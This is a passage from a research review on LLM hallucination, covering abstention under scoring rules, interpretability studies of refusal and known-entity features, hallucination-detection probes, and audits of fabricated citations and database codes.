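In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple safeguard in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, though, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

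The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but they still guessed far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. The experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which version of a system looks better. It does not test the larger claim that years of selection by accuracy made models guess, because it changes how finished models are scored and not how developers train them.

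## What happens inside a model when it answers about something it does not know

Chatbots guess too often, but they do decline some questions. Since 2024, researchers have looked inside models for the mechanism that makes them decline. As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called *activations*. Single activations are hard to interpret, so researchers train a second network to convert them into *features*, patterns of activity that each tend to occur with one recognisable thing, such as Michael Jordan's name. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs. If the answer changes as predicted, the feature probably helps cause it.

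### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million features, traced how those features influenced one another on individual prompts, and then tested their findings on the original model.

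Michael Batkin is a name the model does not recognise. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the model wrote "Pickleball". Pretraining rewards naming a sport here, because such sentences nearly always end with one. But when a user asked the model, as a chat assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it responded with an apology and a statement that it had no definite record of him.

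Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

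Lindsey and colleagues could make the model invent an answer to the Batkin prompt by strengthening the "known answer" features. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening those features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Activating the unfamiliar-name features, however, did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and most interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. They take these results as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

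The researchers then asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. This is a substitution, since the paper is real. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model answered that it could not confidently name one.

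In the Batson prompt the "known answer" features were inactive, and turning them on made the model invent a paper. In the Karpathy prompt several of the features from the Jordan example were active, though more weakly. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Probably the model recognised Karpathy's name and this switched off the refusal, whether or not a correct title was available.

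### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar recognition signal in the open models Gemma 2 (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked each model for facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got none right, and excluded the rest.

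The researchers compared how often each feature was active on known and on unknown entities. They kept the features that separated the two groups well for all four kinds of entity, and found the best ones in the models' middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, the top "unknown" feature was active on the misspelt name "Michael Joordan", on a film called "20 Angry Men" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". "Unknown" features were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

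Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it refuse nearly every time, and removing that feature from the model's parameters greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

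The features that mark a name as known or unknown are also present in the base model, which has not been trained to refuse. Post-training therefore seems to reuse a recognition signal that pretraining produced. The signal also affects recall. In later layers, components called attention heads copy facts about a named entity to the place where the answer begins, and they draw more on the name when the model knows it. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made them draw less on the name, even for names the model knew.

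The agreement between Gemma, Llama and Claude is good evidence that models have some general signal of whether a name is familiar. The detailed circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku has less support. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are selected successes. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats the tracing method on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood, not on refusal. All four models date from 2024, and current ones may work differently.

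### Familiar name, missing detail

If refusal depends on whether the name is familiar, a model should do reasonably well on unfamiliar names, because nothing switches the refusal off. The risk of invention is greater when the name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the requested detail. For example, a chatbot might decline to give the DOI of an obscure article but invent one for a famous article whose DOI it never learned. None of these experiments tested DOIs, and Ferrando and colleagues dropped the half-known entities that would have been most informative.

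A simpler prediction is that models do worst with wholly unknown names, since they have no facts about them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) provide data relevant to both predictions in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave Llama 3 and Mistral models 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's access to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. If it changed by more than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, meaning that it drew on something learned about the subject. One example is "Chicago", which often appears near Obama's name. They called the other errors *unassociated*.

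They measured how familiar each subject was by its monthly Wikipedia page views. The results for Llama were:

| Subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

When the models had to complete every sentence, they did clearly worst on unknown names. But Cheang and colleagues also trained models to refuse instead of making one kind of error, while keeping their correct answers. The models learned to do this for 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

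If those refusal rates could be combined and applied to both rows of the table, errors on the least-viewed subjects would fall from 95% of questions to about 18%, and errors on the most-viewed from 48% to about 16%. This rough calculation suggests that the two predictions apply at different stages. Without refusal training, models err most on unknown names. Refusal training removes most of those errors but a smaller share of the errors about familiar names, so the gap narrows. On these figures, models would make more errors on familiar names than on unknown ones once refusals replaced more than about 86% of unassociated errors, slightly above the 82% that Cheang and colleagues reached.

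### When the model has the answer

A familiar name can also lead to an error when the model has encoded the right detail but fails to recall it. This may have happened in the Karpathy experiment, which doesn't show whether the model had encoded any of his papers.

Simhi and colleagues looked in the activations of their three small models for a difference between errors made from ignorance and errors made despite knowledge. Using these activations, simple classifiers could distinguish correct answers and the two kinds of error with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect. A classifier trained on errors caused by one kind of altered prompt could also predict errors under another, which suggests that quite different prompts, from a factual instruction to a misleading story, can cause a similar failure. However, the models erred on different questions, and classifiers detected a model's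 errors better when trained on that model's own errors.

*Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case of failed recall, in which researchers sampled 1,000 answers to a question and none was right. They then added the right answer to the candidates and scored them all with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Recognising an answer that someone else supplies is easier than producing it, so this doesn't mean that a better prompt would have recovered the fact.

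A model can also be confident when it makes this kind of error. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that, in one setting, about 20% of a Mistral model's hallucinations exceeded a certainty threshold of 0.5. A filter that flags only low-probability answers would miss them.

### Signals while the model writes

Calibration theory gives some reason to expect a visible signal when a model invents a detail. If a model has not learned someone's birthday, it should spread its probability over many dates. Researchers measure such signals by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen false item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

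A model's internal activity can partly predict, before it answers, whether the answer will be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older Gemma chat model that is normally active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. The feature's activation just before the model answered separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.73.

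Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of detecting invented facts as a model writes, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had five open models write long, detailed answers, including legal texts and answers with citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked which names, dates, citations and similar items it could support. Using these labels, the researchers trained probes to score every token as the model wrote it.

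On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe scored 0.87, and one that also made small adjustments to the model scored 0.90. Measures based on token probabilities scored about 0.71, as did semantic entropy, which samples several answers and checks whether their meanings agree. The token-probability measures did better on short trivia answers, scoring between 0.81 and 0.84 on the same model.

Even the better probe flagged only about 72% of the false items at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the true ones. The labels, which came from Claude, were also imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50, and Claude found about 81% of the errors planted in a separate test. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to withhold doubtful answers to short factual questions, they had to withhold about half the correct answers to reduce hallucination meaningfully.

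The probes worked almost as well on text that a different model wrote, with AUC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The signal therefore seems to reflect whether a statement fits what the model reading it has learned. It can't be mainly a trace of inventing the statement, because the reading model didn't write it.

Cheang and colleagues found that this kind of signal works poorly on associated errors, which look like ordinary recall from inside the model. Detectors scored 0.86–0.93 on Llama's unassociated errors but only 0.48–0.69 on its associated ones. Some of the resemblance to recall follows from how the researchers defined associated errors. But it also appeared in a test that played no part in the definition, where disturbing the model's representation of the subject affected associated errors and correct answers in much the same way. A citation that attributes a famous paper to a plausible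 but wrong author may therefore be harder to detect than one with a random name in it.

Two studies trained probes on citations alone. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had Qwen2.5-32B write computer-science references, then fed them back to the model and trained a separate probe for each field. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, read Tülu-3-8B's activations over each whole citation in its original context.

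| Source | Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One field, such as DOI | The same field, new topics | 0.81–0.92 |
| Chen and colleagues | One field | A different field | 0.46–0.59 |
| Naboulsi | Invented and real citations | Citations for new questions | 0.89 |
| Naboulsi | General true and false statements | Invented and real citations | 0.43 |

Invented citations leave a signal inside the model, but it isn't a general mark of falsehood. A probe trained to recognise wrong authors was nearly useless for detecting wrong DOIs. Naboulsi's general truth probe scored 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, but on citations it did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. Obeso and colleagues could detect invented names, dates and citations together because their training data included all three.

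Naboulsi also checked whether the citation probe was just detecting hard questions. This is unlikely, because a probe for difficulty scored only 0.52, although the measure of difficulty was coarse. The result comes from a compressed copy of one small model, because the budget did not cover the planned 70-billion-parameter model. Naboulsi does not conclude that the model knows a citation is fake.

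A signal that predicts an error does not necessarily cause it. *H-Neurons* (2025) found that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict whether it would hallucinate. Chen and colleagues looked for such neurons for each citation field, then changed their activity. Out of 1.77 million neurons, they selected between 30 (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles). Quadrupling the activity of the title neurons cut the share of correct titles from 76% to 5%. Doing the same to the DOI neurons cut the share of correct DOIs from 55% to 38%.

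Switching the neurons off had a much smaller effect. The share of correct titles rose from 76% to 83% and that of correct author lists from 18% to 24%, but accuracy barely changed for DOIs and fell slightly for years and venues. Chen and colleagues tested only about 100 references in each condition, so a six-point change is about six references.

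## Tests that ask models for citations

References are among the easier model outputs to check, because the work named either exists or doesn't, and library databases hold the correct title, authors, year and page numbers. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly asked models for references and counted how many were wrong. The error rates range from a few per cent to 95%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers asked and what they counted.

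### The 2023 baseline

Later work most often starts from Walters and Wilder (2023), *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In April 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 general topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit, with at least five scholarly sources in each. They searched for all 636 references in library databases, on publishers' sites and on the open web, and found no real work corresponding to 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's.

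Both models are obsolete, so the rates are out of date, but the pattern of errors is still informative. Every reference, real or invented, followed American Psychological Association style, and the invented ones had the same small formatting slips as the real ones. About 98% of the invented articles were attributed to real journals. A model that has learned the format and common names well but individual records badly would be expected to make these errors.

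GPT-4's improvement was also uneven. It invented 18% of the journal articles it cited, down from 73% for GPT-3.5, but both models invented 70% of the book chapters they cited (7 of 10 for GPT-3.5 and 16 of 23 for GPT-4). Among references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error, most often in a number or a date.

### Ten models and two thresholds

Naser's audit is far larger, with 69,557 citations from ten models, none of which had a search tool. Naser took 101 topics from four academic fields, told each model to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers it was confident existed, and made each request three times. A program then looked for every citation in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored the match out of 100:

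score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. A citation counts as real if it scores at least 80, and otherwise as hallucinated. Under these weights, a citation with the right authors and year that leaves out half the words of a long title scores 70 and counts as hallucinated. A citation with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors scores 80 and counts as real.

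Naser also gives the rates for a looser threshold of 65:

| Model | Citations | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
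| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all models, the rate falls from 42% to 17%. The lower figure is closer to the share of citations to works that don't exist. Of the citations that Naser counts as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 of these, and it classified 71 as real. It also classified 8 of 75 citations that scored below 65 as real. Correcting for both results still gives about 17%. The checker was a language model, so it may have made mistakes. "Real" means only that the work exists, and many citations that scored between 65 and 79 probably have a garbled title or a missing author.

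The threshold also changes the ranking. In the table, GPT-5-nano drops from second to fifth, and Llama 4 Scout rises from ninth to sixth. This contradicts Naser's statement that the best three and worst two models keep their places under either threshold.

Another set of figures doesn't fit the overall failure rate of 42%. Naser reports that 74.1% of citations failed when the request was for recent advances and 55.0% when it was for the most important papers, but a combined rate has to lie between the rates of its parts.

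The likely explanation is that the total includes another kind of request, in which Naser gave the model a list of candidate papers and told it to pick five. Naser collected 1,515 responses per model. Of these, 303 were to a control prompt and 606 were to the two requests above, which leaves 606 for the lists. At five picks each, that is 3,030 citations per model, or 44% of the total. If most of those picks passed the check, the overall rate would be close to the reported 42%.

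This matters most for GPT-5-mini, which has the lowest rate in the table, 11.4%. If it picked five papers from every list, only about 525 of its 3,555 citations came from memory, and the rate mostly measures how well it copied from a list. The counts don't establish Naser's suggestion that the two GPT-5 models cite only when they are confident.

The strict threshold makes the rates too high as a measure of invention from memory, and the list picks make them too low. If all the picks were real, every non-existent work would be among the roughly 39,000 citations from memory, and the 17% of all citations would become about 30% of those from memory. This rough estimate describes the ten models together better than either 42% or 17%. It doesn't cover the largest models of the time, which Naser left out.

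### Requests for recent work

The gap between 74.1% and 55.0% is still useful, because both figures come from the same models, topics and checking program. All ten models did worse, by 12 to 24 percentage points, when Naser asked for recent work, defined in the prompt as 2020 to 2025. The test doesn't separate papers that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs from earlier ones that had had little time to be mentioned elsewhere.

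In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a steeper pattern when they sorted references by the year the model gave. They asked 13 models for references in 40 branches of computer science and extracted 331,809. They counted a reference as invalid if they found no real title at least 90% similar to it. The invalid share was 28% among references dated 2000 and 99% among those dated 2025.

Xu and colleagues didn't ask for papers from particular years, so their result doesn't mean that a model asked for a paper from 2025 invents one 99% of the time. A model that invents a paper also invents its date, and if it tends to choose a recent one, the invalid references will be concentrated in recent years. Naser's citations show a slight tendency of this kind. The hallucinated ones were dated about 10.5 years back on average, and the verified ones about 11.7.

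There is good evidence that asking for recent work produces more references that fail a check. The size of the effect is less certain because Naser's gap is based on the strict threshold, and many of the references that fail it are real papers with imperfect details.

### Fields with large and small literatures

In Naser's audit, failure rates were lowest in language processing and AI (26.6%), higher in biomedicine (39.4%) and climate science (41.8%), and highest in structural engineering (50.1%). Naser attributes the differences to training data, since AI researchers put most of their papers online for free while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. The verified citations support the idea that models recall what appeared often in their training data. The typical verified paper had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for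 a typical paper in these fields.

However, other differences can distort comparisons between fields. Xu and colleagues found rates from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries, but their prompt named a different example paper for each field. For artificial intelligence, all the references from Grok 4 Fast were invalid, and the researchers found that the model had assembled most of them from the example in the prompt.

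Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, made a closer comparison by staying within psychiatry. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three disorders. Depression has a huge literature, binge eating disorder a moderate one and body dysmorphic disorder a small one. One review of each pair was a general overview, and the other covered digital treatments. The table gives the number of references for which they could find no real work:

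| Disorder | General review | Digital treatments | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

GPT-4o did best on depression in both kinds of review. Body dysmorphic disorder had the highest fabrication rate in the general reviews, and binge eating disorder had the highest in the reviews of digital treatments. The study therefore supports a gap between depression and the other two disorders more than a steady rise in fabrication from more studied to less studied disorders.

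Even that gap depends on just six answers. Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt once, and their statistical tests treat every reference as independent, although references in the same answer share a context and may go wrong together. They also checked how many references to real works were free of error. The figures were 64% for depression, 60% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. (The abstract gives the last as 20 of 34, but the table of results supports 10 of 34.)

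Models have continued to invent references in small specialties. In neurocritical care, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 27% of the references from a GPT model and 50% of those from Grok matched no real publication. Without a larger specialty for comparison, these rates can't show that the specialty's size was the cause.

### References that recur

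A model that has memorised a reference should give the same one again when someone repeats the question, while a model that is inventing one has thousands of plausible options and will usually give a different one each time. Naser's results from repeated requests fit this prediction. Of the citations that a model gave in only one of three runs, 28.6% passed the check, compared with 88.9% of those that it gave at least twice.

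Titles cited by more models were also more likely to pass. Of the titles that only one model cited, 16.5% passed, compared with 87.4% of those that two models cited and 95.6% of those that three or more cited.

Some of this agreement may arise because models that pick citations from the same list of real papers will name many of the same papers, regardless of what they have memorized. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, whose citations may be mostly picked from that list, overlapped more than any other pair.

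Xu and colleagues' results don't have this problem, because they gave the models no lists. They measured how stable a model's references were by repeating a request and calculating

stability = 1 − (number of different titles ÷ total number of references)

GPT-5 scored 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invalid ones, so it hardly ever repeated an invention. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.58 and 0.23, so it repeated some of its inventions. Recurrence is therefore good evidence that a paper exists, but not proof. The titles that recurred most were famous papers, such as "U-Net" in computer vision, so a reader who kept only recurring references would lose many real but obscure ones.

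### Which parts of a reference models learn first

A model can also name a real paper and get its details wrong. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. Of the 100 references, 68 named a real paper with some details wrong, 15 were completely correct, and 17 matched no known paper.

For the real papers, Niimi measured how similar the model's version was to the true record, with a score near 1 for a nearly perfect copy. He compared this with the paper's citation count on Google Scholar, which stands in for the number of times the record appeared in the training data. The fitted line is

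similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Similarity rises by about 0.06 with each doubling of the citation count, whether from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. The correlation between similarity and the logarithm of the count was 0.75.

Niimi also argues that the model begins to shift from making up details to recalling them at about 90 citations, and that it reproduces records almost word for word beyond about 1,200. Both thresholds are uncertain. The 90 is the midpoint of a curve he fitted after rescaling the scores to run from 0 for the worst reference in the sample to 1 for the best, so a different worst reference would change it.

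The threshold of 1,200 citations is the point on the chart where scores begin to bunch near the top. Four of the errors Niimi prints are in references to papers with far more citations, between 2,613 and 19,612. One of these references has an altered title and the wrong year, volume and pages, yet it scores 0.914 for similarity. The gradual rise in scores with citation count is much better supported than either threshold.

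Niimi then checked seven fields separately in the 68 partly wrong references. Titles and first authors became more accurate even at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong below about 1,000 citations and improved above that. Volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning titles and first authors in many kinds of text, whereas volume and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists.

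Two other tests of models without search give a broadly similar order. The figures below are the shares of references to real works in which each field was wrong:

| Field | GPT-4 (Walters and Wilder) | GPT-4o (Linardon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 3% | 16% |
| Authors | 6% | 15% |
| Journal | 4% | 15% |
| Year | 16% | 23% |
| Volume, issue or pages | 13% | 28–30% each |
| DOI | Not reported | 38% |

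The high error rates for page numbers and DOIs fit the statistical theory, since these fields come closest to arbitrary facts.

Niimi's claim that publication years are "essentially unlearned" is harder to accept. He bases it on the finding that their accuracy did not rise with citation count. But he had asked for recent papers, and his answer template had 2023 in the year field. In all four errors he prints, the model gave 2023 for a paper published in 2020, 2021 or 2022. The model may have learned the correct years but answered 2023 because of the prompt.

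Some of the wrong volume numbers seem to follow from the wrong year. When the model changed the year of a *Communications of the ACM* article from 2020 to 2023, it also changed the volume from 63 to 66, which is the correct volume for 2023. It had evidently learned how the journal numbers its volumes.

Other evidence counts against the claim. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Niimi's earlier report on the same 100 references, lists the year among the details that the model tended to reproduce exactly. His later analysis of fields leaves out the 15 completely correct references, all of which had the right year. GPT-4 gave the right year for 84% of the real works it cited, and GPT-4o did so for 77%.

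The most cited paper among the errors Niimi printed is "Generative adversarial networks", by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. GPT-4.1 listed the authors correctly but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Goodfellow has an earlier paper called "Generative adversarial nets", and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. Niimi suggests that the model merged several well-learned records. If so, repeating each record more often in training might not have helped.

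### References from models that can search

Researchers who use a chatbot today often have web search switched on. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search on. They gave the models the title and first author of 931 real papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for each paper's BibTeX entry. A BibTeX entry is a structured record that the typesetting program LaTeX turns into a reference.

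The papers came in three groups. Popular papers were the most cited from 2010 to 2022. Little-cited papers were in the bottom quarter for their journal or conference. Recent papers dated from 2025 and 2026, mostly after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The table shows how often each field was correct:

| Field | Popular | Little cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
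| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Issue number | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| All fields, including type of publication | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

Across all three groups, 83.6% of fields were correct, but only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field. The figures for authors overstate accuracy, because Rao and Callison-Burch checked only the first author's surname, which they had put in the prompt. When they required every author's surname, accuracy fell from 91% to 80%. Most of the title errors were small differences in formatting, so the figures for titles understate accuracy.

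Few of the errors were fabrications. Of all the fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct, 1.8% were fabricated, and 1.0% came from a different paper or another version of the same paper. The 1.8% figure is probably too high, because a language model assigned these labels and marked nearly all mismatched publication types as fabricated, while a human annotator marked them as partly correct.

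Search can change the kind of error a model makes, because the model no longer has to produce everything from memory. If it finds a page about the right paper, it can copy the title, authors and journal, but the page may not give the issue number or DOI. The models left out the issue number in 24.9% of cases and the DOI in 16.0%. A blank is less harmful than an invented number because the reader can see what is missing.

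But the task also reduces invention, because these models received the name of a real paper, while Naser's had to come up with papers themselves. Rao and Callison-Burch did not run the same requests with search switched off, so how much of the difference comes from search is unknown. They also could not tell whether a model had copied a field from a web page or filled it in from memory.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude from the drop in accuracy between popular and recent papers that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. That is plausible, but poor search results explain at least part of the drop. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, although both years are after its October 2024 cutoff. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this fall to search services not having indexed the newest papers. The drop between popular and recent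 papers also varied greatly by model. Gemini still got 83.4% of fields right on recent papers, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude.

The ranking of fields also changes when models can search. Materials science and quantum computing had the highest accuracy (86.8% each), followed by AI (83.1%) and medicine (77.7%), whereas AI had the lowest failure rate in Naser's test without search. Once a model can look papers up, the quality of a field's databases may matter more than how often its papers appear in the training data.

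In a second experiment, a program fetched each paper's record from library databases, and the model used that record to revise its first answer. The share of completely correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

Xu and colleagues' results seem to contradict these findings. They switched on search, together with step-by-step reasoning, for half of their requests, and the average rate of invalid references rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%, while GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. But they used a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and they caution that its settings may not give access to each company's full search system. Their figures are therefore weak evidence that search fails to help, though they do show that switching it on in the settings doesn't guarantee real references.

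### Prompts that leave no room for abstention

Many of these tests make it difficult for a model to say that it doesn't know. The strictest prompt, from Xu and colleagues, required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in a fixed data format, with "no explanations, no additional text, no apologies". The model could leave the DOI and web address empty, but it had to supply authors, a title, a venue and a year for each reference. A model that could recall only six suitable papers could not list just those six without breaking the instructions.

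Niimi also required a fixed number of records and no text around them. He acknowledges that this effectively ruled out "I don't know" as an answer, although his prompt allowed the model to leave uncertain fields blank. Naser told the model to list eight papers and to cite only those it was sure of, so a model confident of only three couldn't follow both instructions. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five sources but left the format open. GPT-3.5 gave fewer than five in 12 of its 42 papers, and in one it added that its references were samples and did not represent actual sources.

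Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring gives a reason to expect more invented citations when a prompt forbids abstention, since the model can then only guess. But none of these studies compared the same request with and without permission to abstain, so they can't show how large the effect is.

The closest evidence is from Xu and colleagues, who compared requests for 10, 20 and 30 references. If models gave their real references first and then made up the rest, longer lists should contain a larger share of invented ones. The researchers found no consistent difference, which suggests that the number requested matters less than one might expect, at least between 10 and 30. The comparison doesn't show what the models would have done if allowed to stop early.

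None of the 3,030 responses to Naser's control prompt contained a formal citation, from which Naser concludes that models don't invent references unless someone asks for them. But the prompt included an instruction not to cite specific papers or authors, so the result shows only that the models followed it. To test whether models add references unasked, a researcher would have to use a prompt that doesn't mention references at all.

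### Why the rates differ so much

The studies differ both in what they asked for and in what they counted as a failure:

| Study | Request | A reference fails if | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | At least 5 sources for a short paper | No real work nearly matches its title and authors | 18% and 55% |
| Linardon and colleagues | At least 20 sources for a review | No real work closely matches its title and authors | 20% |
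| Niimi | 5 recent papers | No real work matches, judged mainly by title | 17% |
| Naser | At least 8 papers, or 5 from a list | Its weighted score is below 80 | 11–57% |
| Xu and colleagues | Exactly 10, 20 or 30 papers | No real title is at least 90% similar | 14–95% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | The record of one named paper, with search | Any field is wrong or missing | 49% |

The failure rate can change several-fold depending on what counts as a failure. In Niimi's sample, 17% of the references were to papers that did not exist, but 85% had something wrong with them. Rao and Callison-Burch's 49% is also the share of references with anything wrong, so it does not show that models with search invent more papers than GPT-4.1 does without search.

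The choice of models explains much of the range within a single study. Xu and colleagues' figures range from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Hunyuan-A13B, a much weaker model from Tencent. They gave both models the same prompts and checked the references in the same way. They also reviewed by hand 400 references that had been marked invalid and confirmed 392 of them, so mistakes in checking can't account for the gap.

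Different tests also affect models differently. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick appear in both of the large audits. DeepSeek's rate was higher in Naser's test than in Xu and colleagues' (29% against 14%), while Llama's was lower (34% against 46%). If one test were just stricter, both models would have had higher rates on it. Naser's list picks, the different subjects and the wording of the prompts could all have affected the two models differently, so it is unsafe to combine rates from separate studies into one ranking of models.

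## Tests of database codes, DOIs and web addresses

A wrong DOI in a citation can mean that the model failed to recall the number or that it confused two papers. Researchers can rule out the second cause by giving the model the correct name of something and asking only for its code. Most of these tests use biomedical databases, which assign a permanent code to each symptom, gene or body part so that computers can match records worded in different ways.

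### Codes that echo a name and codes that do not

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard list of the signs and symptoms of disease, gives tremor the code HP:0001337. The format is learnable, since every HPO code is "HP:" followed by seven digits, but the digits are arbitrary and don't suggest tremor. By contrast, someone who knew how geneticists abbreviate names might guess the gene symbol TP53, which stands for "tumor protein p53".

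Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, compared the two kinds. They gave three models names, asked for the matching codes, and counted only exact matches as correct. GPT-4o, the best of the three, gave the right code for 8.8% of HPO terms and 35.6% of terms from the Gene Ontology (GO), which describes what gene products do and where in the cell they do it. GO codes are as arbitrary as HPO codes. When asked for gene symbols, GPT-4o gave the right one for 95.3% of protein names.

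But symptoms, cell parts and proteins differ in more than their codes. In the journal version, *From memorization to generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) avoid this problem by asking about the same genes twice. HGNC, the committee that names human genes, gives each gene a symbol and a number, so the p53 gene is both TP53 and HGNC:11998.

The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 600 name–code pairs of each kind, then tested it on those pairs and on 600 others left out of fine-tuning. If a model can work out codes from names, training on some pairs should help with the others.

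| Code requested | Average mentions of the code in PubMed Central | GPT-4o correct | Llama, trained pairs: newly right | Llama, unseen pairs: newly right | Llama, unseen pairs: newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO code | 1.0 | 8.8% | 20.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GO code | 8.9 | 33.3% | 42.8% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
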